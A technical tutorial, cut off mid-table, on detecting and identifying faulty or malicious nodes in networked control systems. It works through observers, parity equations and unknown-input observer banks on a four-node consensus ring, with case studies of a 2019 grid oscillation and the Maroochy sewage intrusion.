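# Fault detection and identification of misbehaving nodes in networked control systems

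## Networks, nominal behaviour and misbehaving nodes

A networked control system is a control system whose parts are in different places and exchange measurements and commands through a wired or wireless network. Examples include power grids, water networks and groups of automated vehicles. Each part, or node, has a state, such as a generator's frequency or a vehicle's speed, and updates it by a fixed rule that uses what the node receives from its neighbours. If one node departs from its rule, the effects spread to nodes that are working correctly. Fault detection and identification is the study of what an observer who sees only part of the network can work out about whether a node is misbehaving and, if so, which one.

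In practice, the two questions can have very different answers. On 11 January 2019, the output of a steam turbine at a Florida power plant began to swing by about 200 megawatts every four seconds. NERC, the North American grid's reliability body, traced the swings to a bad connection in a voltage-measuring transformer (*Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance*, 2019). The turbine's controls computed a false mismatch between steam going in and power coming out, and shut the steam valves. Output fell, the mismatch vanished, a timer released the valves, and the cycle began again. The plant took a two-out-of-three vote among its power readings, but all three came from the same failed transformer.

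The oscillation's frequency was close to a natural frequency of the grid, so the whole eastern interconnection oscillated with it, with power swings of about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. Grid operators noticed quickly but could not find the source. Some took generators off automatic control, which had no effect, and several were considering shutting down large units when the plant's staff tripped the turbine after 18 minutes. The wider grid's operators did not confirm the source until several hours later.

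### The model

To reason about such cases one needs a statement of what every node is supposed to do. The standard one is linear and runs in discrete time steps. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, write it as

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_K u_K(t)
y_j(t) = C_j x(t)
```

Here x(t) is a column of n numbers, one for each node's state at step t. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the weight that node i gives to node j's value when it updates its state. This entry can be nonzero only if node i receives messages from node j, so the pattern of zeros in A reflects the communication graph. With no misbehaviour, the first line reduces to the nominal model, x(t+1) = Ax(t).

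K is the set of misbehaving nodes. The vector u_K(t) contains one signal for each of them, and B_K is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds each signal to the corresponding node. A node misbehaves if its signal is ever nonzero. For the observer at node j, the matrix C_j picks out the states that node j can read, and y_j(t) is the resulting vector of measurements. The observer does not measure u_K, so the literature calls u_K an unknown input.

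An added signal can represent many kinds of failure, because the signal may depend on the state. If node i replaces its row of weights A_i with another row A'_i, the result is the same as keeping A_i and adding u_i(t) = (A'_i − A_i)x(t). The same subtraction works for a nonlinear rule. A defective link can also be represented as an added input. If the message from node i reaches node j with an error e(t), node j's next state is off by e(t) times the weight on that link. In the model, the fault therefore appears at the receiving node, so an engineer who has correctly identified node j still has to check the links that lead into it.

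Power grids take this form when linearised around an operating point. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012), the states are the angles and frequencies of the generators, the weights come from the electrical properties of the transmission lines, and further algebraic equations describe the loads. Their version also allows an unknown input on the measurements, to represent a sensor that gives wrong readings while the physical process runs normally.

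### Four nodes in a ring

In the simplest update rule worth studying, each node replaces its value with a weighted average of the values it receives. This is the case when the weights in each row of A are nonnegative and sum to one. If some power of A also has only positive entries, all nodes converge to a common value. This process is called linear consensus, and engineers use it to let sensors agree on a clock or vehicles on a velocity. A network of four nodes can illustrate most of the ways it can fail.

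```
        2
      /   \
    1       3
      \   /
        4

            | 1  1  0  1 |
A  =  1/3 · | 1  1  1  0 |
            | 0  1  1  1 |
            | 1  0  1  1 |
```

Each node replaces its value with the unweighted average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. Node 1 is the observer. It can measure its own state and those of nodes 2 and 4, but not that of node 3. Including a node's own value in its measurements follows the convention in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022).

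Removing nodes 2 and 4 from the ring leaves no path from node 3 to node 1, so these two nodes form a vertex cut. Removing any single node leaves the others connected, so the smallest vertex cut has two nodes and the graph has connectivity 2. By Menger's theorem, connectivity is also the largest number of paths that can always be found between two nodes such that the paths share only their endpoints. For nodes 3 and 1, these paths are 3-2-1 and 3-4-1. All the information node 1 receives about node 3 travels along one of them, which is why connectivity will limit how many misbehaving nodes an observer can identify.

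Nodes 1, 2 and 4 start at 0 and node 3 starts at 12. The nominal rule keeps the sum of the values constant, so all four settle at the average, 3. If node 3 instead jams and stays at 12 forever, the model represents the fault as the input u_3(t) = 12 − A_3 x(t), which replaces the nominal update with the constant 12.

| Step | Node 1, nominal | Nodes 2 and 4, nominal | Node 1, node 3 stuck | Nodes 2 and 4, node 3 stuck | Input u_3 |
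|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 3.01 | 7.11 | 8.54 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 10.35 | 10.83 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 11.81 | 11.87 | 0.09 |

The network goes to 12, for a reason that applies beyond this example. Let z(t) collect the values of the healthy nodes and let c be the stuck node's constant value. Then z(t+1) = Qz(t) + Rc, where Q contains the weights that healthy nodes give one another and R the weights that they give the stuck node. Each row of A sums to one, so if every node holds c, the network stays there. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of any such Q lie strictly inside the unit circle, so the network converges to c from every starting point. In the ring, the largest eigenvalue of Q is (1 + √2)/3, or about 0.80, so the remaining gap shrinks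 by about a fifth at each step. Plain averaging therefore has no resilience to a stuck node, which can take a consensus network of any size to any value it holds. If the misbehaving node's signal keeps varying, the others may never agree.

The last column of the table shows that the input shrinks as the neighbours' values approach 12, because once they hold 12, the rule would keep the misbehaving node at 12 anyway. An observer who arrives at step 20 sees a network that appears to work normally, with its nodes roughly agreed on the wrong number.

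### Detection and identification

Detection means deciding whether any node is misbehaving, and identification, which much of the fault-diagnosis literature calls isolation, means determining which nodes are. An input is undetectable from node j if there are two initial states, x_1 and x_2, such that the measurements from x_1 with the input equal, at every step, the measurements from x_2 without it. The definition uses two initial states because the observer does not usually know the network's initial state, and a different one may explain an unusual measurement without any misbehaviour. An input from the set K_1 is unidentifiable if a different set K_2, with some input of its own, could have produced the same measurements. Every undetectable input is also unidentifiable, because the same measurements could have occurred with no input at all.

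Pasqualetti and colleagues draw the same distinction using a monitor, an algorithm that returns a yes or no and a set of suspected nodes. The monitor detects an attack if it returns yes, and identifies the attack only if the set is exactly K, so a set that includes even one well-behaved node does not identify it.

In the stuck-node run, node 1 can carry out both tasks with simple arithmetic. At step 1 it reads 4 from each neighbour, as it would in a healthy network. At step 2 it reads 5.33, whereas the nominal run gives 2.67. Node 2 averages its own value with those of nodes 1 and 3, so node 1 can calculate node 3's value at step 1, which it does not receive directly, as 3 × 5.33 − 0 − 4 ≈ 12. The same calculation one step earlier shows that node 3 also held 12 at step 0, and its rule should then have reduced that value to 4. Node 1 can therefore detect the fault after two steps. The readings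 from node 4 give the same result.

Identifying the misbehaving nodes from these readings depends on how many there might be. If there is at most one, only node 3 fits the readings. If there might be two, nodes 2 and 4 could together have produced the same readings while node 3 followed its rule. Identification is always relative to a list of the sets of nodes that might be misbehaving, and the definition in the 2010 paper explicitly includes such a list. Observers that are unaffected by chosen inputs make it possible to test each set on the list systematically instead of by hand.

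### Faults, attacks and messages

A malicious node may know the whole system and, unlike a faulty node, may choose its signal to stay hidden from the observer and collude with other nodes. These assumptions are deliberately the worst case, and they change which nodes are of most concern. Pirani and colleagues point out that a single random fault among n nodes affects any particular node with probability 1/n, which is small in a large network, whereas an attacker can target the node whose loss splits the network. In the ring, two colluders who wanted to control the information node 1 receives about node 3 would take over nodes 2 and 4.

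The literature uses "faulty" and "malicious" inconsistently. Pasqualetti and colleagues draw much the same distinction as above, but then define a set of nodes as malicious if its input is unidentifiable and as faulty otherwise, because an unidentifiable input must satisfy an exact equation, which an accident will hardly ever do. In the ring, however, if any two nodes may misbehave, the jammed node 3 has an unidentifiable input, since nodes 2 and 4 could have imitated it. The definition therefore classes a broken part as malicious. It seems better to use "malicious" to describe what a node is able to do and to treat identifiability separately.

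A node that broadcasts sends the same message to all its neighbours, as happens over open radio or when neighbours observe the node directly with cameras. Over point-to-point links, such as separate wires, a node can send each neighbour a different message. Pirani and colleagues call a node that can do this "Byzantine" and use "malicious" for one that sends the same wrong value to everyone. The 2010 paper uses "Byzantine" for any malicious node but assumes broadcast throughout, so its bounds do not cover nodes that send conflicting messages.

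The equations above assume broadcast, since each node has a single state that all its neighbours read. The hand calculation relied on this assumption. Node 1 could check node 3's update only because the values it read from nodes 2 and 4 were the same values that node 3 had received. If node 3 sent 12 to node 2 and 0 to node 4, the model would have to represent the conflict as inputs at nodes 2 and 4, even though both are healthy.

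### The Maroochy case

Requiring every message to carry proof of its sender might keep intruders out and make it unnecessary to detect misbehaving nodes. The best-known test of this idea, though an imperfect one, comes from the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. It had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that received commands and sent alarms over a private radio network. Early in 2000, pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms failed to arrive, and the central computer lost contact with stations.

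Abrams and Weiss reconstruct the attack in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Vitek Boden had been site supervisor for the contractor that installed the system. He resigned in December 1999, and in January the council refused to hire him. He then drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and a stolen station computer, issuing commands. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks and rivers.

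The staff noticed the symptoms at once but took them for a fault. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the contractor came back to reinstall and check the system, which had no logging until early February, and nearly two months of troubleshooting passed before investigators considered malice. The new logs wrongly identified pumping station 14 as the source, because the stolen computer was using its address. An investigator inspected the station and found nothing wrong with it. He changed its address to 3, so that any further message from address 14 would be known to be false. On 16 March he temporarily blocked those messages, and the intruder switched to address 1. On 23 April, messages using station 4's address disabled alarms at four stations, and that night police stopped Boden's car and found the computer in it. According to the court record at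 Queensland Judgments, Boden was sentenced to two years' imprisonment. On appeal, the court set aside six of his convictions but left the sentence unchanged.

Maroochy does not quite fit Pasqualetti and colleagues' description of it as an insider attack by "authorized entities", the kind that authentication cannot stop. Boden was no longer authorised, the system had almost no cyber security defences, and Abrams and Weiss list device authentication among the controls that could have prevented or limited the attack. The case does show that a valid address is not evidence that the device using it is behaving correctly.

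Authentication establishes who sent a message, but it does not test whether the content fits the physical process. If Boden had sent the same commands as an insider in November 1999, when he was site supervisor and had his own credentials, he would have passed every identity check and the pumps would still have stopped. The same problem can arise without an attacker, as it did with the Florida turbine, where the false reading came from the plant's own transformer.

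A different kind of check exposed the Maroochy intruder: comparing what the network did with what its own rules allowed. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage systems, observed that even after the reinstallation, the station settings kept changing in ways that the system could not have produced automatically.

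## Generating residuals with an observer

In the stuck-node run, node 1 used its neighbours' readings to work out what value node 3 must have held. An observer is an algorithm that does this at every step, using partial measurements to estimate the full state of a system. In the ring, it would run on node 1. The residual is the difference between the measurements the observer predicts and the ones that arrive. It stays at or near zero as long as every node follows its rule.

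### From a copy of the model to a residual

The simplest predictor is a copy of the nominal model that runs alongside the real network. It is reliable only if it starts in the right state. Suppose node 3 starts at 12, but node 1 has no access to that value and sets it to 0 in its copy. All four values in the copy then stay at 0 while the healthy ring settles at 3, so the predictions remain wrong by 3 although nothing has failed.

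The remedy is to feed the prediction error back into the copy. If x̂(t) is the estimated state, the observer is

```
x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + G (C x̂(t) − y(t))
r(t)   = C x̂(t) − y(t)
```

The gain matrix G sets how strongly each prediction error corrects each estimate. David Luenberger introduced this type of observer, now called the Luenberger observer, in the 1960s.

The real network follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Lf(t). Here L and f do the work that B_K and u_K did earlier: f_i(t) is the signal that the i-th suspected fault adds, and the column L_i shows where it enters. Let e(t) = x̂(t) − x(t) be the estimation error. Subtracting the network's equation from the observer's gives

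```
e(t+1) = (A + GC) e(t) − L f(t)
r(t)   = C e(t)
```

The true state has dropped out, so the error depends only on its starting value and on the faults. Applying the first line repeatedly separates the two effects:

```
r(t) = C (A+GC)^t e(0)  −  Σ C (A+GC)^(t−1−k) L f(k),   k = 0, …, t−1
```

The first term comes from the error in the initial state estimate and decays to zero if all eigenvalues of A + GC lie inside the unit circle. A gain G that achieves this always exists if the system is observable, which means that fault-free measurements over time determine the initial state.

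In the ring, a convenient gain G replaces the estimates for nodes 1, 2 and 4 with their measured values before each prediction, which leaves only node 3 to estimate. The matrix A + GC then keeps the third column of A and is zero elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1/3 and three zeros, so an error in the estimate of node 3 shrinks to a third of its size at each step. The error appears one step later in the residuals for nodes 2 and 4, which are equal, while the residual for node 1 is zero. The table gives the residual for node 2.

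| Step | Healthy ring, guess 0 | Node 3 stuck, guess 12 | Node 3 stuck, guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.00 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −2.67 | −4.00 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −2.67 | −3.11 |
| 4 | −0.15 | −2.37 | −2.52 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −1.98 | −2.02 |

At step 1, the healthy and jammed rings produce the same residual when both start from the same wrong guess. By step 5, the guess contributes only 0.05, and nearly all of the jammed ring's residual of 2.02 comes from the fault. A nonzero residual therefore counts as evidence of a fault only after the initial error has died out.

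Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, if the initial state is known and the set of attacked nodes is detectable, the residual of such an observer is zero at all times only when there is no attack. If the initial state is unknown, the detector has to wait for the estimation error to die away, and an input that fades at least as fast may go unnoticed. For example, a single disturbance of 12 at node 3 produces the residuals −4, −1.33, −0.44 and so on, exactly the sequence that a wrong guess of the initial state produces. The jammed node's input fades by only about a fifth per step, so its residual outlasts the initial error, though it is down to about 0.08 by step 20. The alarm threshold depends on the measurement noise.

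### Parity equations

A different approach removes the unknown initial state by algebra. Van Schalkwyk (1991), in *Control System Failure Monitoring Using Generalized Parity Relations*, illustrates it with a vehicle of mass m under a commanded force F. If v is the measured velocity, then over a short interval Δt

```
v(t+Δt) − v(t) − F Δt / m = 0
```

The starting velocity does not matter because the equation compares two readings. If the velocity sensor fails or the engine delivers a force other than the one commanded, the left side is no longer zero.

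A parity equation is a fixed combination of readings and known commands, over a finite window, that equals zero whenever the system follows its model. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, treat all such combinations as a "parity space". In a healthy network without commands, s successive measurements stacked into one vector equal O x(t), where O consists of the blocks C, CA, and so on up to CA^(s−1). Any row vector p with pO = 0 therefore gives zero when multiplied by the stacked measurements, whatever the initial state x(t). Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, give the version with known commands, whose effect one subtracts first.

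For the ring, three successive readings are enough to test node 3:

```
3 y_2(t+2) − 2 y_2(t+1) − y_1(t+1) + (y_1(t) − y_4(t)) / 3 = 0
```

Here y_i is the reading of node i. At t = 0 the healthy run gives 3 × 2.67 − 2 × 4 = 0. The stuck run gives 3 × 5.33 − 2 × 4 = 8, which equals the input u_3(0) that represents the jam.

In discrete time, a designer can place all eigenvalues of A + GC at zero, so the initial error vanishes completely after a few steps. Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky (1986), in *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, point out that the observer's residuals are then parity relations. In the ring, this requires one more correction, which subtracts a third of node 4's residual from the next estimates of nodes 2, 3 and 4. The effect of a wrong initial guess is then gone by step 2, when the jam produces a residual of −2.67, which is the parity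 value of 8 divided by −3.

A parity equation suits an engineer who needs an answer soon after start-up. An observer lets the designer choose slower eigenvalues, which average over a longer history. Massoumnia and colleagues consider the lack of this choice a disadvantage of parity equations when measurements are noisy.

### Giving each fault its own direction

Neither of the two equations above is enough to identify a fault on its own. A nonzero value in the vehicle's equation might come from the sensor or the engine. An input at node 2 also makes the ring's equation nonzero, because the equation uses node 2's readings to reconstruct node 3. One solution is to write several equations that respond to different faults. Van Schalkwyk describes equations that each use a single sensor, so a broken sensor affects only its own equation, while a broken actuator generally affects them all.

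A residual with several components has a direction as well as a size, and the direction can help identify a fault. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971) uses this direction to find which component has failed, so that the control system can restructure itself. Beard's detection filter is an observer whose gain keeps the effect of each fault on a fixed line in the space of residuals. The size of the residual varies with the fault's signal, but the line identifies the fault. H. L. Jones developed the filter further in a 1973 thesis.

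The method is easiest to see when the observer receives every state. The designer can then choose G so that A + GC is a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying an error by this matrix changes its length but not the line it lies on, so a fault that enters along L_i produces an error that stays along L_i.

In the ring, node 1 cannot read node 3, but the first gain still gives every node its own line. With the residual's components in the order of nodes 1, 2 and 4, the lines are:

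- node 1: (1, 0, 0)
- node 2: (0, 1, 0)
- node 3: (0, 1, 1)
- node 4: (0, 0, 1)

With a correct initial guess, the jam gives the residual (0, −2.67, −2.67) at step 2. If at most one node is misbehaving, it has to be node 3.

A gain can give good estimates without having this property. If the fast correction described above used node 2's residual instead of node 4's, the initial error would still vanish in two steps. But a single unit disturbance at node 2 would give the residual (0, −1, 0) at one step and (0, 1/3, 1/3) at the next, and the second residual lies on node 3's line. Beard warned that a filter designed for state estimation would succeed as a detection filter only "by mere coincidence". An estimator should suppress every error as far as possible, but a detection filter has to keep the errors caused by faults recognisable.

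Beard also gave a test for whether one gain can work for several faults and still leave the designer free to choose the eigenvalues. The test covers faults whose lines are linearly independent, and his results for other faults were incomplete. *A geometric approach to the synthesis of failure detection filters* (Massoumnia, 1986) recast the problem in terms of subspaces. For a given gain G, fault i can move the estimation error only within V_i, the smallest subspace that contains L_i and that A + GC maps into itself. Every residual that fault i can cause therefore lies in CV_i. The observer separates the faults if each CV_i is nonzero and intersects the sum of the others only at zero. Any residual then splits uniquely into one part for each fault, even when several faults occur at once.

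The subspaces change with the gain, so a designer cannot yet use this condition to determine whether a suitable gain exists. For each fault, Massoumnia found the smallest subspace to which any gain could confine the fault's effect. A suitable gain exists if and only if these smallest subspaces meet the same condition. They depend only on A, C and L, so the designer can check the condition without trying out gains.

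### A test that fits on one page

When each fault enters through a single column L_i, the condition can be checked with a short calculation. For each fault, the first nonzero vector in the sequence CL_i, CAL_i, CA²L_i, … is written CA^(d−1)L_i, where d is the number of steps the fault takes to reach the measurements. Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel (2020) state in *Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems* that one observer can separate the faults if and only if every fault has such a vector and these vectors are linearly independent. Beard used the same independence condition in 1971 to define what he called output separable faults.

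No choice of the gain G removes this condition, because the gain acts only on the residual, and a fault does not affect the residual until it reaches the measurements. The fault's first effect on the residual therefore lies along CA^(d−1)L_i for every G. If these vectors are linearly dependent, some combination of faults has the same first effect as another fault.

Independence is also enough. The designer needs a gain that satisfies

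```
G C A^(d−1) L_i = −A^d L_i     for every fault i
```

Because the vectors that G multiplies are independent, a single G can satisfy all these equations. With this G, after a fault first appears in the residual, the correction cancels what remains of it in the estimation error. The residual due to fault i is therefore that fault's signal, delayed by d steps and directed along that fault's vector.

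For the ring, C selects nodes 1, 2 and 4, and L_i is the column with a one in position i.

| Faulty node | C L_i | C A L_i | d | First nonzero vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | not needed | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | not needed | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | (0, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | not needed | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

Suppose nodes 2 and 3 are the only suspects and both might be misbehaving. Their vectors are independent, so they pass the test. Node 1 takes node 3's contribution from the last component of the residual, which only node 3 affects, and subtracts it from the middle component to get node 2's contribution. For the residual (0, −2.67, −2.67), node 2's contribution is zero, so the fault is at node 3 alone.

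If node 4 is also a suspect, the test fails because (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) is three times node 3's vector. Nodes 2 and 4 are the two colluders from the earlier example. If each adds 2.67 in its update to step 2, 2.67 in the next and 2.37 in the one after, and continues in this way, node 1 receives exactly the readings it would get if node 3 were jammed. A better algorithm could not tell the two cases apart from these readings.

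The test covers faults that may occur together. Massoumnia and colleagues show that if at most one node misbehaves at a time, it is enough to distinguish any two faults from each other. No two of the ring's four vectors lie on the same line, so under this assumption node 1 can identify which of the four nodes is misbehaving. It could not separate four simultaneous faults with only three measurements.

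### When the test passes but the observer fails

Jia and colleagues assume that the initial estimation error is zero and do not require it to die out otherwise. An example in Beard's thesis shows why this matters. It has three states, two measurements, and two faults that pass the test:

```
      | 0  3  4 |         | 0  1  0 |         | 0 |         |   1  |
A  =  | 1  2  3 |    C =  | 0  0  1 |    L_1= | 0 |    L_2= | −1/2 |
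      | 0  2  5 |                             | 1 |         |  1/2 |
```

The first nonzero vectors, CL_1 = (0, 1) and CL_2 = (−1/2, 1/2), are independent, but any gain that keeps both faults on their lines leaves one eigenvalue of A + GC fixed at 2. Beard's example runs in continuous time, where every initial error decays to zero only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. Any initial error in the direction associated with the eigenvalue 2 grows like e^(2t) and soon makes the estimate useless. Beard concluded that the two faults need two separate filters.

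A small change to the fault can reverse the result. If the middle entry of L_2 is 1/2 instead of −1/2, the fixed eigenvalue is −2, and a single filter works. Massoumnia confirmed that the designer can choose all the eigenvalues freely if and only if the faults are mutually detectable, a stronger condition that Beard's own test checks. Passing the rank test does not guarantee a usable filter for a real system, so the next step is to compute the eigenvalues.

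Failing the test rules out a single observer with fixed directions, but it may still be possible to tell the faults apart, because two faults with the same first trace may leave different traces later. Massoumnia and colleagues show that a separate residual generator for each fault can distinguish simultaneous faults under a weaker condition called left-invertibility, which means that two different sets of fault signals never produce the same measurements from a known initial state. The ring with suspects 2, 3 and 4 also fails this condition.

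### What the method assumes

This method depends on a correct model. Li and colleagues note that model errors and unknown disturbances affect the residual, as faults do. Suppose that node 3 is healthy but gives its own value a weight of 0.4 and its neighbours 0.3 each, while the observer's model uses 1/3 for all three. In the first update, node 3 moves to 4.8 instead of the predicted 4. The difference of 0.8 is a tenth of the jam's initial input. The residual lies on node 3's line, so node 1 would wrongly identify node 3 as faulty.

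Identifying faults may be more vulnerable to model error than detecting them, because it also requires the fault directions to be preserved. Massoumnia and colleagues describe their residual generator as "a finely tuned processor" and regard keeping faults separated under model error as a much harder problem than keeping the filter stable. Seiler, Bokor and colleagues later wrote in *Robust model matching for geometric fault detection filters* that such filters isolate faults extremely well, but that engineers generally assume they are sensitive to model uncertainty and noise.

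The observer must also receive every legitimate command. If an operator raises node 2's value by 1 and the observer receives the same command, the change affects both the network and the observer's copy, so it cancels out of the error. If the observer doesn't receive the command, the residual is (0, −1, 0), just as if node 2 had failed.

The method assumes that faults are additive and enter through known columns of L. It makes no assumption about how a fault develops over time, so the designer does not have to list in advance the ways a part can break.

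Sensor faults fit this form less neatly because a false reading enters the residual both directly and through the correction G, which feeds it into the estimates. Beard found that even when the sensors cover the whole state, the residual from a broken sensor generally lies in a plane rather than on a line. Two such planes can intersect, and a residual that stays on their intersection could come from either sensor.

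## Banks of unknown-input observers

A bank of unknown-input observers (UIOs) is a set of state estimators that run on the same measurements, each with an error that does not depend on certain chosen unknown inputs. Each observer is made insensitive to a different suspect node, whereas a detection filter must separate all the faults with one gain. If node 2 misbehaves, the observer that does not rely on node 2's update rule still predicts the measurements correctly, while the other observers' predictions go wrong.

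### Removing the unknown input from the error

For any one observer in the bank, the unknown inputs fall into two groups:

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + B d(t) + L f(t)
y(t)   = C x(t)
```

The vector d(t) holds the signals that this observer has to ignore, and the columns of B show where they enter. The signals of the remaining suspects are in f(t). Known commands cancel as before, so the equations leave them out. The UIO has the form

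```
z(t+1) = F z(t) + K y(t)
x̂(t)   = z(t) + H y(t)
```

A Luenberger observer has no term like Hy(t). This term puts the current measurement straight into the estimate, which then need not rely on a prediction where the model may be wrong. Let T = I − HC. The error e(t) = x̂(t) − x(t) equals z(t) − Tx(t), and substituting the equations above gives

```
e(t+1) = F e(t) + (F T + K C − T A) x(t) − T B d(t) − T L f(t)
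```

The true state x(t) must drop out, and so must d(t). The first is easy: for any matrix K_1, setting F = TA − K_1C and K = K_1 + FH makes the bracket zero. The second requires TB = 0. What remains is

```
e(t+1) = F e(t) − T L f(t)
r(t)   = C e(t)
```

The ignored signal has no effect on the residual, whatever its size or shape, while the other suspects still affect it through TL. As with the Luenberger observer, the initial error decays to zero if all eigenvalues of F lie inside the unit circle. The same algebra works in continuous time.

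### When such an observer exists

TB = 0 is the same as HCB = B, so H has to rebuild B from CB. A suitable H exists exactly when

```
rank(CB) = rank(B)
```

An ignored signal must affect the measurements as soon as it changes the state, and different combinations of ignored signals must affect them differently. The observer discards its prediction wherever an ignored signal enters, so it needs a measurement to replace that prediction.

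The second condition is that all invariant zeros are stable. An invariant zero is a number λ for which the ignored inputs, growing or shrinking as λ^t, can keep the measurements at exactly zero while a nonzero state also evolves as λ^t. The observer receives no information about this hidden motion. If |λ| < 1, the motion dies out and takes the estimation error with it. Otherwise the estimate can stay wrong forever. As a rank test, the matrix

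```
| λI − A   B |
|   C      0 |
```

must have rank n + rank(B) for every λ with |λ| ≥ 1.

The ring has such a zero if the observer on node 1 must ignore both node 2 and node 4. These two nodes can hold their values at 0 whatever node 3 sends them. Node 3 then averages its own value with two zeros, so its value shrinks to a third at each step, and λ = 1/3. The observer exists, but no gain can make its error in node 3's value shrink faster than that.

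*Bridging Centralized and Distributed Frameworks in Unknown Input Observer Design* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two conditions together are equivalent to a single geometric one. For each set of ignored inputs, there is a smallest subspace that contains everything the observer cannot estimate independently of those inputs. The UIO exists if and only if every nonzero vector in that subspace produces a nonzero sensor reading. Equivalent conditions hold for UIOs built from recorded data instead of a model.

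### Two ways to arrange a bank

In the dedicated scheme, each residual responds to only one fault, so every nonzero residual indicates a misbehaving node, even if several nodes misbehave at once. With p independent measurements, CB has rank at most p, so a UIO can be decoupled from at most p independent inputs. Decoupling it from exactly p inputs uses all the measurements, and no fault can then affect its residual. A useful observer can therefore be decoupled from at most p − 1 suspects. Since each observer must be decoupled from every suspect except one, the scheme can handle at most p suspects.

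In the generalised scheme, each residual is unaffected by one fault and responds to all the others. Each observer then has to be decoupled from only one input, which is much easier to achieve, but the bank can identify only one misbehaving node at a time.

For the ring, node 1 can run three observers of this second kind, each ignoring one of nodes 1, 2 and 4. In the observer that ignores node 2, B has a one in the second position, so CB = (0, 1, 0) and the rank condition holds. The matrix H copies the reading of node 2 into the estimate, and T is the identity matrix with its second diagonal entry set to zero. The observer therefore reads node 2's value rather than predicting it, and uses that value to predict the values of the other nodes. With the same correction as in the earlier observer, the error in node 3's estimate again shrinks to a third at each step.

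Once the initial error has died out, the three residuals give this decision table:

| Misbehaving node | Observer ignoring node 1 | Observer ignoring node 2 | Observer ignoring node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | zero | zero | zero |
| 1 | zero | nonzero | nonzero |
| 2 | nonzero | zero | nonzero |
| 4 | nonzero | nonzero | zero |
| 3 | nonzero | nonzero | nonzero |

Suppose node 2 sticks at 0 while node 3 starts at 12 and follows its rule. With a correct initial guess, the observer that ignores node 1 and the observer that ignores node 4 both predict 4 for node 2 at step 1, so their residuals are 4 in that component. The observer that ignores node 2 has a residual of zero. In practice, noise makes every residual nonzero, so the decision rule compares the residuals' sizes with thresholds. Node k is at fault if the residual of the observer that ignores it is below its threshold and all the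 other residuals are at or above theirs.

When node 3 jams at 12, all three residuals are nonzero at step 2. If at most one node is misbehaving, it must be node 3. A dedicated bank for nodes 1, 2 and 4 would wrongly flag nodes 2 and 4, because their residuals would both be −2.67 while the residual for node 1 would be zero. The dedicated bank cannot also cover node 3, because three measurements are too few for four suspect nodes.

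The generalised bank fails differently when nodes 1 and 2 misbehave together. All three of its residuals are nonzero, and the table wrongly indicates node 3. A designer can add observers insensitive to pairs of nodes, then triples, until the bank in effect searches every candidate set, but the number of observers grows quickly.

### A node the observer cannot read

The bank has no observer that is unaffected by an unknown input at node 3. For such an input, B has its single 1 in the third position. Node 1 does not measure node 3, so CB = 0 and no matrix H can satisfy HCB = B. As the earlier test for separating faults showed, an input at node 3 takes two steps to reach the measurements.

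The observer can solve this problem by waiting one step. Because CB = 0, the next measurement is y(t+1) = CAx(t), which does not depend on the input at step t. The observer can therefore treat y(t) and y(t+1) as one longer measurement of x(t), and the rank condition then uses CB stacked on CAB. In the ring, CAB = (0, 1/3, 1/3), so the condition holds and a delayed UIO can estimate x(t) at step t + 1. If the stacked column were still zero, the observer would have to wait for further measurements.

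In the ring, the delayed estimate is the hand calculation that exposed the jam. Node 1 can do it with the readings of either neighbour:

```
x_3(t) = 3 y_2(t+1) − y_2(t) − y_1(t)
x_3(t) = 3 y_4(t+1) − y_4(t) − y_1(t)
```

The difference between the two results is a residual that does not depend on node 3's behavior. In the jam the two results agree, so the residual is zero. If node 2 is stuck at 0 instead, the first formula gives 0 at t = 0 and the second gives 12. Together with a check on node 1's update, this residual fills the missing column of the decision table. If nodes 1 and 2 misbehave together, all four residuals are now nonzero, so the pair can no longer be mistaken for node 3. Nodes 2 and 4 can still produce the same pattern as node 3 if they collude.

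Recovering the input itself takes two steps, as in the parity equation, because it requires node 3's value at two successive steps. An input at node 2, which node 1 reads directly, takes one step to recover. The delay also makes the result more sensitive to noise. An error of 0.1 in the later reading of node 2 becomes an error of 0.3 in node 3's value, because the formula divides by the averaging weight of 1/3.

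### Nodes that watch their neighbours

The ring's nodes have one state each, but vehicles and generators need at least two, because a force changes a vehicle's velocity first and its position only afterwards. Shames, Teixeira and colleagues design banks for networks of such second-order nodes in *Distributed Fault Detection for Interconnected Second-Order Systems with Applications to Power Networks*. Each node runs one UIO per neighbour, using only the measurements available to it, and applies the generalised scheme's rule.

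In their first consensus rule, node i has position ξ_i and velocity ζ_i, and its acceleration u_i satisfies

```
m_i u_i = −d_i ζ_i + Σ w_ij (ξ_j − ξ_i)
```

where the sum runs over the neighbours, m_i acts as a mass, d_i as friction and w_ij as the stiffness of a spring between two nodes. Whether node i can build a UIO that ignores a faulty neighbour depends on where the fault enters and on what node i measures for itself and its neighbours:

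| Fault enters | Measured | Does the UIO exist? |
|---|---|---|
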